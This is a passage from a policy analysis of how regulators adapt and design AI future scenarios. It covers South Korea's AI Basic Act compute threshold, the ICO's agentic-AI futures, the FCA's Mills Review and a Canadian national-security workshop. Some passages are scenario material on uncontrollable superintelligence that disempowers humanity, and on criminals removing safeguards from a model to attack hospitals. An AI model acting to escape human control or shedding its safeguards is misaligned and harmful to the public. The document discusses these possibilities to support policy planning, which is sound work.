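Climate researchers have been adapting broad scenarios in this way for much longer. During the 2010s, they wrote five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how population, education, technology and the world economy might change by 2100. The pathways leave out new climate policy so that other researchers can add it and measure its effect.

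Others have since written versions of the global pathways for particular countries and sectors, including a set for European farming. In the UK version of the pathway about rivalry between regions, the UK eventually breaks apart. This fits a world of nationalism and weak cooperation, but nobody could deduce it from the global pathway. The example shows why adaptation is useful, because a British planner with only the global version would probably have assumed that the UK stayed whole.

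The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, has published shared climate scenarios since 2020, with figures for variables such as carbon prices and economic output. The Bank of England adapted them for a 2021 exercise with large banks and insurers. It used three 30-year scenarios: early climate policy, late climate policy and no additional policy. Without additional policy, much of the worst physical damage would come after the 30 years ended, so the Bank brought forward damage that it would otherwise have expected between 2050 and 2080. The Bank explained this large change in timing and the reason for it, so readers could tell that the scenario was not a forecast of 2050.

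The Bank deliberately included government policy in its scenarios because it wanted to know whether lenders could cope with a sudden rise in carbon prices, and it doesn't set climate policy itself. An authority can also include policy in its scenarios when it wants to test companies, but it needs a baseline without policy when it wants to test its own rule.

AI regulators can copy these habits but not the arithmetic behind them. Researchers can check many parts of a national population or climate scenario numerically, because national population projections should add up to the world total and climate models convert emissions into temperatures. There is no agreed way to convert training compute into incidents at a hospital, and a capability score of 3 can't be divided among countries, so checking an AI scenario against its source mostly means comparing the two texts.

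The climate pathways have also lasted longer. Researchers have used the same five for about a decade, whereas GO-Science wrote a new set of AI scenarios after three years. An AI regulator that spends 18 months adapting a set of scenarios may finish just as they go out of date. AI companies can also respond quickly to the rule that the regulator is testing, so the regulator has to consider their responses in the test. For example, a developer can stop training just below a compute threshold.

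### What has to match the original

A policy-specific scenario should agree with its source about everything the authority can't control, including how capable AI is, which countries lead, whether chips are scarce, and the order of events. If AI companies lose much of their value in 2028 in the source, they shouldn't be spending freely in early 2029 in the adaptation unless the author explains where the money came from.

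GO-Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across government, even though it expects the real future to combine elements of several of them. If the health department and the interior ministry each change the Take-Off scenario without saying so, both will report that their plans survive it, and nobody will notice that they tested those plans against different scenarios.

The authority can add local details, quantify what the original only describes, and leave out anything that doesn't affect its duties. It can also change an original score or date, but should then label the result a variant. DHSC's longer trajectories and the Bank of England's earlier timing of damage are both legitimate, provided that readers know about them.

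### A procedure for regulators

The following steps should work for most regulators, whichever broad scenario set they start from.

1. **Fix the decision.** The team writes down what the authority has to decide, what its options are and when it must choose. "Should manufacturers seek approval for every update?" is a decision. "What does AI mean for medical devices?" is not, and a scenario written to answer it could include almost anything.
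2. **Name the regulated parties and the legal powers.** The team lists who has duties under the law, how the authority would learn of a breach and what it could then do. It also lists those who affect the outcome but have no duties, such as a foreign developer whose model a regulated company uses.
3. **Sort the variables.** Fixed variables come straight from the original. Reinterpreted variables keep their original value but describe it in terms the authority uses, so that "moderate adoption" might become "a third of hospitals use AI to read scans". New variables cover things the original doesn't mention. Anything the authority can decide for itself belongs with the options.
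4. **Trace each variable to a consequence for the regulator.** The consequence should be something an official would notice, such as more applications, a missing record or an order that nobody obeys. If the team can't get from a variable to a consequence in two or three steps, the variable can stay in the background or go.
5. **Check the result against the original.** Somebody who didn't write the adaptation compares the two and marks every contradiction as either a mistake or a deliberate change. The new variables also need checking against one another, since each may fit the original while two of them clash.

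Sorting the variables usually takes the most judgement, because the authority partly controls many of them, such as the number of updates in the devices example. The team can split such a variable in two. It would set how often manufacturers want to update their products as part of the scenario, then test the rule to work out how often they actually would.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act suits a worked example because it places safety duties on AI above a compute threshold and officials haven't settled some of the details. The Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

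The safety duties are in Article 32. According to BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), comments on a draft notice by a software-industry lobby, the article covers AI that meets all three of these conditions:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

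The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

It isn't clear which models these conditions cover. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that in January the government believed no existing model met them. In ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026), vice minister Ryu Je-myung described the duty as preparation for superintelligent AI that no company had yet built. Yet CFG's projections used an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, well above the threshold. Either officials didn't accept such estimates or they were relying on the other two conditions, which are much harder to measure. A scenario for this law therefore can't just count models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

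The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, until 22 January 2027, and The Korea Herald reports that officials may extend it. During that time, the ministry will investigate and fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026). After that, a company that breaks the rules will first receive an order to correct the problem. If it ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

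Foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea if they have global annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users there. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). A small foreign developer that gives its model away might not meet any of them, even if many Korean companies build on the model.

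The draft notice would place the duties on the original developer of a covered model and on any AI business whose "substantial" changes turn another model into a covered one. Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt an existing model, would count towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, but companies could leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to performance. A company would have to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it, then describe its initial response within seven days of that report and explain the outcome within 15 days of the same report.

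BSA objects that the notice doesn't define "substantial" in either place. It also points out that a company that fine-tunes a model usually can't inspect the original training. The company that knows least about how the AI was built could therefore have all the duties, while the original developer has none because its model was below the threshold. BSA would make companies responsible only for the risks that their own changes create. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and it has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its point about information seems right.

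The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026. The ministry set up a group in March to review the Act, and BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still a suitable test. The Act has also changed since it passed, but the amendments described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern matters such as training specialists and encouraging public bodies to use AI. Some of these amendments have been in force since January, and the rest were due in July.

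### Illustration: Open Frontier for the Korean ministry

This example adapts Open Frontier for the officials who enforce Article 32. In that GO-Science scenario, AI progress slows and cheap open-weight models spread. In the example, the officials must decide who has the safety duties when one company releases an open-weight model and another modifies it. They can either give the second company all the duties, as in the draft notice, or limit its duties to the risks from its own changes, as BSA suggests.

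The scenario excludes both options and any other new Korean policy. It includes the Act and the decree because they are already law. The ministry promised a grace period of "at least" a year, and the example assumes that it ends in January 2027 because an extension would be a new policy. The scenario can also include British policy, which GO-Science had to leave out, although it makes little difference here.

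The regulated parties are the original developers, many of them abroad, and the Korean companies that modify their models. The table sorts the variables.

| Variable | Treatment | In the Korean version | Consequence for the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Fixed | Progress slows after 2028, but AI can still run cyberattacks that last for weeks | Modified models can still do serious harm |
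| Distribution and access | Reinterpreted | Korean companies mostly build on Chinese open-weight models | Many modifiers at home, few original developers within reach |
| Security | Reinterpreted | Users remove safeguards from copies that nobody monitors | Companies learn about incidents late or never |
| Adoption | Reinterpreted | Technology and finance companies give AI agents a lot of autonomy | Most submissions come from a few sectors |
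| Labour displacement | Fixed | Companies in exposed sectors lay off junior staff | No direct consequence under Article 32, so it stays in the background |
| Global cooperation | Reinterpreted | Conflict in East Asia and poor relations with China | Requests for training records go unanswered |
| Training compute of popular models | New | Some are just below 10²⁶ FLOP | Fine-tuning can take a model over the threshold |
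| Developers' presence in South Korea | New | Some have no local sales or representative | There is nobody in the country to receive an order |

Here is the resulting scenario. All its events and figures are invented, apart from those taken from GO-Science.

> In January 2027 the grace period ends and the ministry begins to enforce Article 32. Most of the companies it deals with are large American developers with representatives in Seoul. In 2028, conflict in East Asia interrupts the supply of AI chips. South Korea stays out of the fighting, but its companies can't get enough computing power to run the best closed models. They turn to open-weight models that need less of it, most of them Chinese, and the leading American developers lose much of their value. By 2030, products based on modified open-weight models are sold by 45 Korean companies. One of the most popular models comes from a small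 Chinese developer with no sales in South Korea. Ministry analysts estimate that its training took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the developer won't confirm this. A software company in Seoul trains the model for a further 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to manage corporate networks. The company says half of this training only taught the model to handle Korean documents. That spring, criminals obtain a copy of the modified model, remove its safeguards and use it in a three-week attack on regional hospitals. The software company finds out from the news. It can tell the ministry what it changed, but not how the original developer trained the model or what tests it ran. The Chinese developer doesn't reply to the ministry's letters.

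The scenario doesn't say whether Article 32 covers the modified model, because that depends on the rule under consideration. Under the draft notice, the model's total training compute would be 9 × 10²⁵ + 1.5 × 10²⁵ = 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just above the threshold of 10²⁶. If the model also met the other two conditions and the changes counted as substantial, the software company would take on all the duties, including assessing risks from training it never saw. If the ministry agreed to leave out more than a third of the extra training, the total would fall below the threshold and neither company would have any duties. An official would therefore have to decide whether to believe the software company's claim that half of the extra training made no real difference, with a great deal of money at stake for the company.

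The ministry could reasonably say that the modified model meets the condition about the most advanced technology, because open-weight models are close to the frontier in this scenario. That would be harder to say if the best closed models were far ahead. A model might also meet the condition when a company releases it but not two years later, when thousands of copies are still in use.

The ministry can also estimate its workload. Suppose each submission takes 200 hours to review and an official works 1,500 hours a year. One official can manage if five of the 45 companies are covered, but the ministry needs six if all 45 are. The original scenario gives no figures for training compute, so the team can't say which case is more likely and should use both staffing estimates in the stress test.

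Most of the adaptation passes the check against the original. The dates, the scarce computing power, the Chinese models and the weeks-long cyberattacks all come from GO-Science, and none of its six scores has changed. The conflict is the hardest part to adapt. For a British reader, it mainly affects the supply of chips. South Korea is in the region and makes much of the memory used in AI chips, so a reader in Seoul would ask whether the country's factories were still running. If South Korea joined the fighting, Article 32 would be a low priority, and the scenario would no longer help with the decision. Keeping the country out of the war is consistent with the original, but it is still an assumption that the team should write down.

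Some Korean officials might also doubt that their companies would rely on Chinese models, since the country is allied with the United States and has its own AI developers. Chinese systems are only the default in the original scenario, so the team could let banks and public bodies use American or Korean models without contradicting it. If the team made those models dominant throughout the country, the ministry would be dealing mainly with developers it could reach. That would also be worth testing, as a separately named variant.

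## Scenarios made for particular authorities

Some authorities design their own scenarios around their duties instead of adapting a broad set, which gets them to the relevant details sooner. But each authority then decides alone which futures to leave out, and a data protection regulator, a financial regulator and a group of security officials have made very different choices.

### The ICO's four futures for AI agents

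The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. In January 2026 it published a report on agentic AI, meaning AI that uses tools and takes actions as well as producing text. The ICO was the first data protection regulator to address the subject, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The report includes scenarios that look two to five years ahead, which the ICO describes as a new approach.

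The ICO's *Annex I* explains how it made its scenarios. At two internal workshops, participants played the parts of people and organisations with a stake in AI agents, while the organisers added events to an imagined timeline. The ICO also interviewed academics, interest groups and companies. It then drew up a long list of variables, which workshop participants cut to three: how capable agents are, how widely people adopt them and how diverse the market is. Before choosing two of these, the ICO sketched four scenarios for each possible pair, twelve in all, and compared the insights they gave. This comparison is worth copying, because a team that fixes its two variables at the start never finds out whether another pair would have produced more useful scenarios.

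The ICO chose capability and adoption. The table summarises the results, from the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Main source of harm | Number of cases | Difficulty of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | People give agents tasks they can't do | Small | Mostly familiar complaints and data breaches |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | Low | High | Agents fail often, and organisations deploy them carelessly | Large | The ICO gets used to them over time |
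| Agents in waiting | High | Low | People misuse agents that work well | Small | High, and no two cases are alike |
| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents work as intended but invade privacy, or do what a careless or malicious user asks | Large | High, with mistakes hard to spot |

The remedy depends on the source of the harm. Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to vet tenants. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", the agent confuses two applicants with the same name and sends one of them the other's bank statements. Better software would prevent this, and so might an employee who checked each message. In "Ubiquitous agents", the agent finds everything an applicant has posted online about an illness and a divorce, and gives the landlord an accurate summary. More reliable software wouldn't help, so the ICO would have to restrict what the agency may look for.

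The ICO describes the number of cases and their difficulty without putting figures on either. An invented example shows why an authority needs to estimate both. Suppose a routine complaint takes 4 hours, a complex investigation takes 200, and a caseworker works 1,500 hours a year. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", 10,000 routine complaints would need 27 caseworkers. In "Agents in waiting", 50 complex investigations would need only seven, but they would all have to be specialists. In "Ubiquitous agents", 1,000 complex investigations would need 133. An authority that looked only at the number of cases would wrongly conclude that "Just good enough to be everywhere" was the hardest future to staff.

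"Agents in waiting" also fills a gap in the GO-Science set, where every scenario with highly capable AI also has high adoption. The ICO offers several explanations for low adoption, including cost, public distrust and the time firms need to reorganise. But it also mentions missing liability rules and organisations' fear of legal trouble, and some of that fear is about the law the ICO enforces. Before using this scenario to test clearer guidance, the ICO would have to work out how much the guidance itself would raise adoption.

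Capability is the weaker of the two variables because it combines autonomy, reliability, alignment and several other qualities. The ICO admits that these qualities may not improve together, but it assumes that developers in its high-capability futures have also become better at controlling agents. As a result, no scenario has agents that are very good at completing tasks but bad at following instructions, which is arguably the worst combination for personal data.

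### Whether to include AI that speeds up AI research

Even in its high-capability futures, the ICO doesn't assume that agents will transform AI research and make capability grow exponentially. It doesn't explain this limit, but the limit is reasonable because data protection law would be a poor tool against a superintelligent system, and the ICO alone could do little about one. Officials who want to think about that future can use GO-Science's Take-Off.

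Current evidence also falls well short of showing a runaway process, in which AI progress keeps speeding itself up. METR estimates that AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and AI still does badly at research that calls for judgement.

But AI progress could upset the ICO's plans even without running away. If the whole industry moved at twice its earlier pace, the next two to five years would bring as much progress as four to ten years used to. This is a rough guide, since METR studied only one company. The direction of change is clearer, because OpenAI's agents also became much better at research tasks during 2026. Both measurements came out after the ICO published its scenarios, and they make its high-capability futures look closer than they did in January.

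In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's financial regulator, Mills (2026) accepts that experts dispute whether AI could improve itself with little human help. But he points out that even partial self-improvement could leave supervisors less time to adapt. For the ICO, this could mean finishing guidance on agents that companies have already replaced. An agent might also be updated several times during an investigation, leaving the investigator with no working copy of the version that caused the harm.

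The ICO was probably right to leave out superintelligence but wrong to leave out faster progress. It could use its existing scenarios to cover faster progress, by writing a variant in which the world goes from "Scarce, simple agents" to "Ubiquitous agents" within a year. This would also show how its staff and guidance would cope with the change, which is hard to see from four separate end states.

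### The Mills Review's spectrum of autonomy

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could transform retail financial services by 2030 and beyond, and the review came out in July 2026. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) lists among its evidence 140 written submissions, a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups and a comparison with other countries. The call for submissions was open for only about four weeks.

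Mills didn't write contrasting futures. He used a spectrum with five levels, named after the role of the human:

- As an *operator*, a person uses AI as a tool, for example to explain the terms of an account.
- As a *collaborator*, a person works with AI, perhaps to compare savings products.
- As a *consultant*, a person gives guidance and makes the decision, while AI takes the lead and recommends an option.
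- As an *approver*, a person authorises a transfer that AI has prepared.
- As an *observer*, a person monitors AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

The names are easy to misread. Mills recommends letting AI prepare the FCA's work while human supervisors stay responsible for key decisions. Yet he writes at one point that the FCA should move towards "AI as Approver", which would mean the opposite, with AI authorising what people propose.

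He combines the spectrum with four shifts in the market. Firms build AI into almost everything they do, and consumers delegate financial decisions to agents. Whoever controls the agents gains power over which products people see. Fraud and cyberattacks become faster and cheaper, and defences have to keep up.

Other regulators will probably find Mills's assessment of when each set of rules comes under strain most useful. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for what happens in their part of a firm, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The advice boundary separates regulated personal advice from general guidance. The regulatory perimeter determines which activities need FCA authorisation. Operational resilience rules require firms to keep important services running.

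| Rules | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Work well | Work well | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Consumer Duty | Work well | Work well | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure |
| Advice boundary | Work well | Work well | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Firms may exploit gaps |
| Regulatory perimeter | Work well | Harder to apply | Pressure emerging | Under pressure | May no longer fit |
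| Operational resilience | Harder to apply | Harder to apply | Harder to apply | Under pressure | Failures may spread across the system |

These are judgements based largely on what firms and other stakeholders told the review, not measurements of how often the rules have failed. An FCA official can still use them to decide where to look first. For example, a chatbot that recommends a pension could cause problems for the regulatory perimeter long before anyone has trouble identifying the responsible senior manager.

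Mills makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board:

1. Review the perimeter within three to six months, looking at people who use general-purpose AI for financial decisions.
2. Coordinate better with other authorities, including on a plan for AI failures that affect many firms at once.
3. Monitor the move towards more autonomous AI and clarify how existing rules apply to it.
4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess models itself and rely less on what firms and developers say about them.
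5. Lay the foundations for agentic finance, such as ways to show whom an agent acts for, what it may do and who is liable.
6. Build AI-enabled supervision that can spot problems across the whole market.
7. Develop a trusted AI service, run in the public interest, to help people manage their money.

### What a single direction gains and loses

A spectrum lets officials discuss rules without first agreeing how fast AI will improve. It can also show how AI's autonomy varies within a single firm. One bank might let AI move customers' savings around with little supervision while its staff still decide every difficult mortgage application. A conventional scenario would tend to give the whole industry one level of autonomy.

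The drawback is that Mills barely considers a change of course. He writes that the pace of the transition is uncertain but "The direction is clear." He accepts that many services will never become fully autonomous, and that some people doubt AI will become capable enough. But he doesn't explore a future in which firms go back to closer human control, perhaps after a faulty agent empties thousands of accounts, or one in which consumers refuse to delegate. His own survey gives a reason to take consumer refusal seriously, since one in five UK adults is open to AI making decisions for them and most apparently aren't yet. If they never change their minds, much of the work on agentic finance will have been wasted.

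A spectrum of autonomy also suits some risks better than others. Operational resilience is the only row in the table with a problem at every level, because the problem comes from dependence on a few AI providers. If every bank used the same chatbot just to summarise documents, an outage would still affect them all. This risk differs between two of GO-Science's scenarios, even though autonomy could be the same in both. It is severe in Transformation Economy, where two American companies dominate. In Open Frontier, firms can choose among cheap open-weight models, so the FCA would worry less about outages and more about who maintains the models.

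For the fifth recommendation, Mills prefers to develop standards for agents through the FCA's existing work on Open Finance, which concerns the sharing of customers' financial data. He admits that AI agents may become widespread before this work is finished. The main alternative is a separate protocol for trusted agents, and he suggests that the FCA could pursue both. The best choice depends on whether agents become common in two years or six, and a pair of scenarios with different speeds of adoption would have made that clear.

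His figures on AI progress suggest that the shorter period deserves attention. He cites a long-run doubling time of seven months for time horizons and says that growth has been faster recently. The figures in his footnote, about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, give a doubling time of about three months. Even the low end of the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate gives a doubling time of less than four months.

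Mills treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, as a disruption of unknown timing, alongside quantum computing, and doesn't assume it will arrive by 2030. He writes that neither technology needs to drive his analysis but that both should shape the approach he recommends. It's hard to see what difference AGI made, since all seven recommendations would make sense to someone who expected AI to improve steadily without ever reaching it. The closest he comes to preparing for AGI is asking the FCA to adapt its rules more quickly.

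### The Ottawa national security workshop

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the government's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on extreme AI scenarios. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and AI industry representatives.

The organisers sent participants a background paper in advance, and the published scenarios are adapted from it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combine three uncertainties:

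- **Capability in 2030.** Progress stalls, reaches a plateau, continues fast, accelerates to AGI or grows exponentially to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far surpasses people at nearly everything.
- **Controllability.** People either can or can't reliably control AI systems.
- **Leading developers.** There are many, a few close rivals or only one.

This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, which they reduced to five scenarios:

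- In AI Stall, AI hardly improves but becomes more reliable and spreads widely, including to criminals and terrorists.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI outperforms people at many tasks but remains short of AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is about to slow down or explode.
- In Hypercompetition, several companies or governments each control an ASI, which could lead to catastrophic war.
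- In Hyperpower, a single company or government controls the only ASI and could use it to impose a global tyranny.
- In Rogue ASI, nobody can control the technology, and it disempowers or destroys humanity.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because these are more challenging and governments tend to neglect them. They even included controllable ASI, which they consider highly unlikely by 2030, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. This was a good decision, because officials who hope for that outcome should have to think about who would be in control.

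Some of their other selection rules are harder to defend. They skipped AGI because they thought the stage would be brief, since its owner could run many fast copies and soon reach ASI. But the copies would still need chips and time for experiments, so the stage might last for years. They also assumed that less capable AI would be easier to control, and left out every future in which AI is both limited and unreliable. The ICO's "Just good enough to be everywhere" resembles one of the futures they discarded.

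Precarious Precipice has also become outdated quickly. In its scenario for 2030, agents can complete coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days. Public models could already do much of this in November 2026. The scenario's millions of humanoid robots are still some way off, but a security official imagining AI agents in 2030 should now start from more capable agents than the scenario describes.

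### What the participants concluded

The group discussing AI Stall thought that adoption alone would transform national security, even without better AI. In Precarious Precipice, participants worried that people would forget how to do automated work by hand. The group discussing an American Hyperpower named nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap became too wide. It added that the mere belief that somebody had ASI could cause a conflict. Governments may have to respond to such a belief long before anyone can check it.

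That group also debated whether ASI might solve major world problems. The group that considered a Chinese Hyperpower identified no benefits, and some members called it the worst thing that could happen. This difference probably reflects who took part as well as the scenarios. China might well put ASI to worse uses than the United States would, but a cure for a disease would be a benefit whoever discovered it.

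The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years, and that the worst risks will probably require international cooperation. This conclusion partly reflects the organisers' choice of scenarios. Three of the five involved ASI, so participants were bound to spend much of the day on it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also give an argument that doesn't depend on the workshop. They write that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI arriving in the next five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, given the stakes. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate. The argument is convincing for cheap precautions, such as an emergency plan, but it doesn't show which expensive ones are worthwhile. To judge that, a government would also need to know how much a measure costs and how much it reduces the danger.

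They divide their proposed measures into "no regrets" actions, which should help in most or all scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Because AI might advance suddenly, they suggest that governments may need to start on both kinds now. But some of the bets conflict, so a government can prepare for them all but can't carry them all out at once. For example, they propose removing regulatory barriers to rapid adoption in AI Stall, but in Precarious Precipice they propose international limits on the overall level of adoption if people are losing their role in decisions.

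The "no regrets" label is also too generous. One action given that label is investing in wider access to computing power, which would help businesses in AI Stall. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves list wide access to chips among the factors that increase the number of leading developers. If anyone who builds ASI might lose control of it, a government could regret that investment a great deal.

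### The Dutch data protection authority

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, also coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. Its vision for generative AI, *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), includes scenarios for 2030 and a separate chapter on the future the authority wants. The authority discussed its findings with a small group of experts, then consulted the public on a draft in May 2025.

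ECP's *Break-out sessie* (2025), notes from a session led by one of the authority's inspectors, describes a draft with four scenarios based on two uncertainties: whether people would use responsible AI products and how effective European law would be. Participants preferred scenario B but thought the authority would find it hard to bring about. They also wanted the authority to spell out its role in each scenario. In the final document, the authority warns against three futures, including a "Wild West" in which generative AI grows unchecked, according to GRC Report's *Dutch Regulator Warns Generative AI Risks Becoming a ‘Wild West’*.

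These scenarios are partly normative, since both uncertainties have an obviously good end and a bad one. That suits a document meant to start a public debate, but it makes the scenarios less useful for testing the authority's own plans. If European law is effective in a scenario, Dutch enforcement is presumably part of the reason, so the scenario already includes the authority's success. The authority could avoid this by treating the content of EU law and companies' willingness to comply as the uncertainties, then testing its own enforcement in the resulting scenarios.

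### How the designs compare

The British and Canadian exercises differ in almost every respect that matters to a regulator.

| | ICO | Mills | Cass-Beggs and da Mota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span | Two to five years from January 2026 | To 2030 and beyond | 2030, though users can move the date |
| Most extreme case | Powerful, fairly reliable agents everywhere | AI acts continuously while people monitor it; AGI gets a short discussion | ASI that nobody can control |
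| Use of numbers | None for agents, cases or harm | Many for today's market, but no dates for reaching each level of autonomy | A few dates and an illustrative 5% chance |
| Link to a decision | Informs future policy thinking | Seven recommendations to a named board, one with a deadline | Long lists of actions for governments in general |

All three exercises cover 2030, but they differ in how much happens by then. The most capable AI in the ICO's scenarios would be unremarkable in Hyperpower, so an official who read only one of the two would get a very narrow idea of what 2030 might be like. The difference comes partly from the authorities' duties. A data protection regulator has to consider thousands of small errors that would never reach a security service, and can do little about the catastrophes that a security service has to consider.

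None of these scenarios uses numbers well enough for an authority to plan staffing or budgets. The ICO was best placed to do this because it had already asked what cases and complaints it would see in each scenario. It could have added low and high estimates of the number of cases, based on its records on earlier technologies.

Mills has by far the strongest link to a decision. An FCA board member can accept or reject each recommendation, and the perimeter review is due by early January 2027. The ICO planned to update its guidance on automated decisions mainly because the law had changed, and it doesn't explain how the four futures would affect the new text. Other data protection authorities have moved faster. Iglesias's *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* reports that Spain's authority published guidance on agentic AI in February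 2026, including a duty to design and document how data flows through each system. The Dutch authority warned people not to use agent tools such as OpenClaw. The head of the ICO then described agentic AI as a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*.

A regulator could combine the British designs fairly easily. It would list its rules and mark the level of autonomy at which each comes under strain, as Mills did, then use the ICO's four futures to estimate how many organisations would reach that level. The devices regulator, for example, might have a rule that assumes a radiologist approves every scan report. The rule would come under strain once software issued reports by itself and the radiologist only monitored them. In "Agents in waiting", that might happen at three research hospitals, which the regulator could visit individually.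 But the regulator would need a different rule in "Ubiquitous agents", where it might happen at most hospitals in the country.

Separately designed scenarios become a problem when authorities share responsibility for the same system. Suppose an AI agent reads a customer's emails, finds a cheaper insurance policy and pays for it. The ICO oversees how the agent uses the emails, and the FCA oversees how the insurer treats the customer. The UK's digital regulators, including the ICO and FCA, published a joint paper on agentic AI in March 2026. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* says that such agents fall under several bodies of law at once and expose gaps between them. If the ICO plans for few people to use agents while the FCA builds the infrastructure for millions of them, the FCA could encourage people to delegate their finances before the ICO has enough staff to handle the complaints.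 The two regulators don't need identical scenarios to prevent this, but they should at least agree on low and high estimates of how many people will use such agents.

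## Testing a proposed rule against the scenarios

Once an authority has scenarios that fit its duties, it can use them to look for weaknesses in a rule while the rule is still easy to change. The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises.

| Exercise | Starts from | Steps | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | A proposed policy and all five scenarios | Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now | A more robust policy, with its assumptions written down |
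| Backcasting | A future that the government wants | Officials work backwards from 2030 to today, list the necessary actions, and separate what the country controls from what it can only influence | A shared vision for 2030 and a roadmap |
| Shocks | A plan and an unexpected event | Officials ask which scenarios the event makes more likely, how it changes the risks in their sector, and which preparations would help | A list of vulnerabilities and contingency plans |

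A regulator with a draft rule mostly needs stress testing. Backcasting is more useful earlier, when officials know what they want but haven't decided how to get it. Suppose the South Korean ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act wants, by 2030, to be able to test any widely used model within a week of a serious incident. It would need trained testers by 2029, so it would have to start hiring in 2028. Before that, companies would have to start keeping a working copy of every version they release, because the ministry can't test a version that no longer exists.

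*Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes a small exercise of this kind at Georgetown University. Participants imagined 25 years of growth, collapse, continuation or transformation. They then wrote AI rules for those futures, such as a ban on deepfakes in political advertising, and plotted when each rule would have to take effect. Twenty-five years is far too long a horizon for a compute threshold, but plotting the dates is useful because if a law takes three years to pass, legislators have to start on it three years before it is needed.

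GO-Science distinguishes three kinds of shock and gives an AI example of each:

- **A policy that people expect to work fails.** Governments and leading developers agree on checks for AI systems, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its possible uses.
- **A trend that people expect to continue stops.** Big technology companies have always caught up quickly when a competitor got ahead, but this time they don't.
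- **Something happens that nobody expected.** Every country supports the same safety standards.

Officials could be unprepared even for good news, as in the last example. If every country accepted the same safety tests, South Korea would have to decide quickly whether companies still needed to send it separate paperwork.

### South Korea's compute threshold in five futures

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, which puts safety duties on certain AI trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, shows what a stress test can find. The scenarios below are from GO-Science, but the judgements about the law are illustrative and don't come from any official assessment. These judgements assume that the ministry adopts its draft notice unchanged and treats the best models of the day as meeting the law's other two conditions.

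| Scenario | Whom does the rule cover? | Can the ministry see a breach? | Can it act in time? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Many developers, including some with ordinary models | Usually | Yes | Paperwork for fairly harmless AI |
| Open Frontier | Korean companies that modify models, but few original developers | Rarely | No | Heavy duties for companies that know little about the original training |
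| Augmented Growth | Several American developers and some Korean companies that adapt their models | Usually, with help from allies | Usually | Some duplication of international standards |
| Transformation Economy | Mainly two American companies | Only if they disclose enough | Perhaps, if they cooperate | A supplier might restrict access to its models |
| Take-Off | The public versions of American models | No | No | False reassurance |

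In Slow Burn, the law works but doesn't achieve much, because defenders already keep up with most attackers. It also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, about when progress slows in this scenario. Epoch AI projects more than 200 by the start of 2030 if current trends continue. If 148 models were on sale in South Korea and each submission took 200 hours to review, the ministry would need 20 officials, and many of them would be reviewing submissions for models that were ordinary by then.

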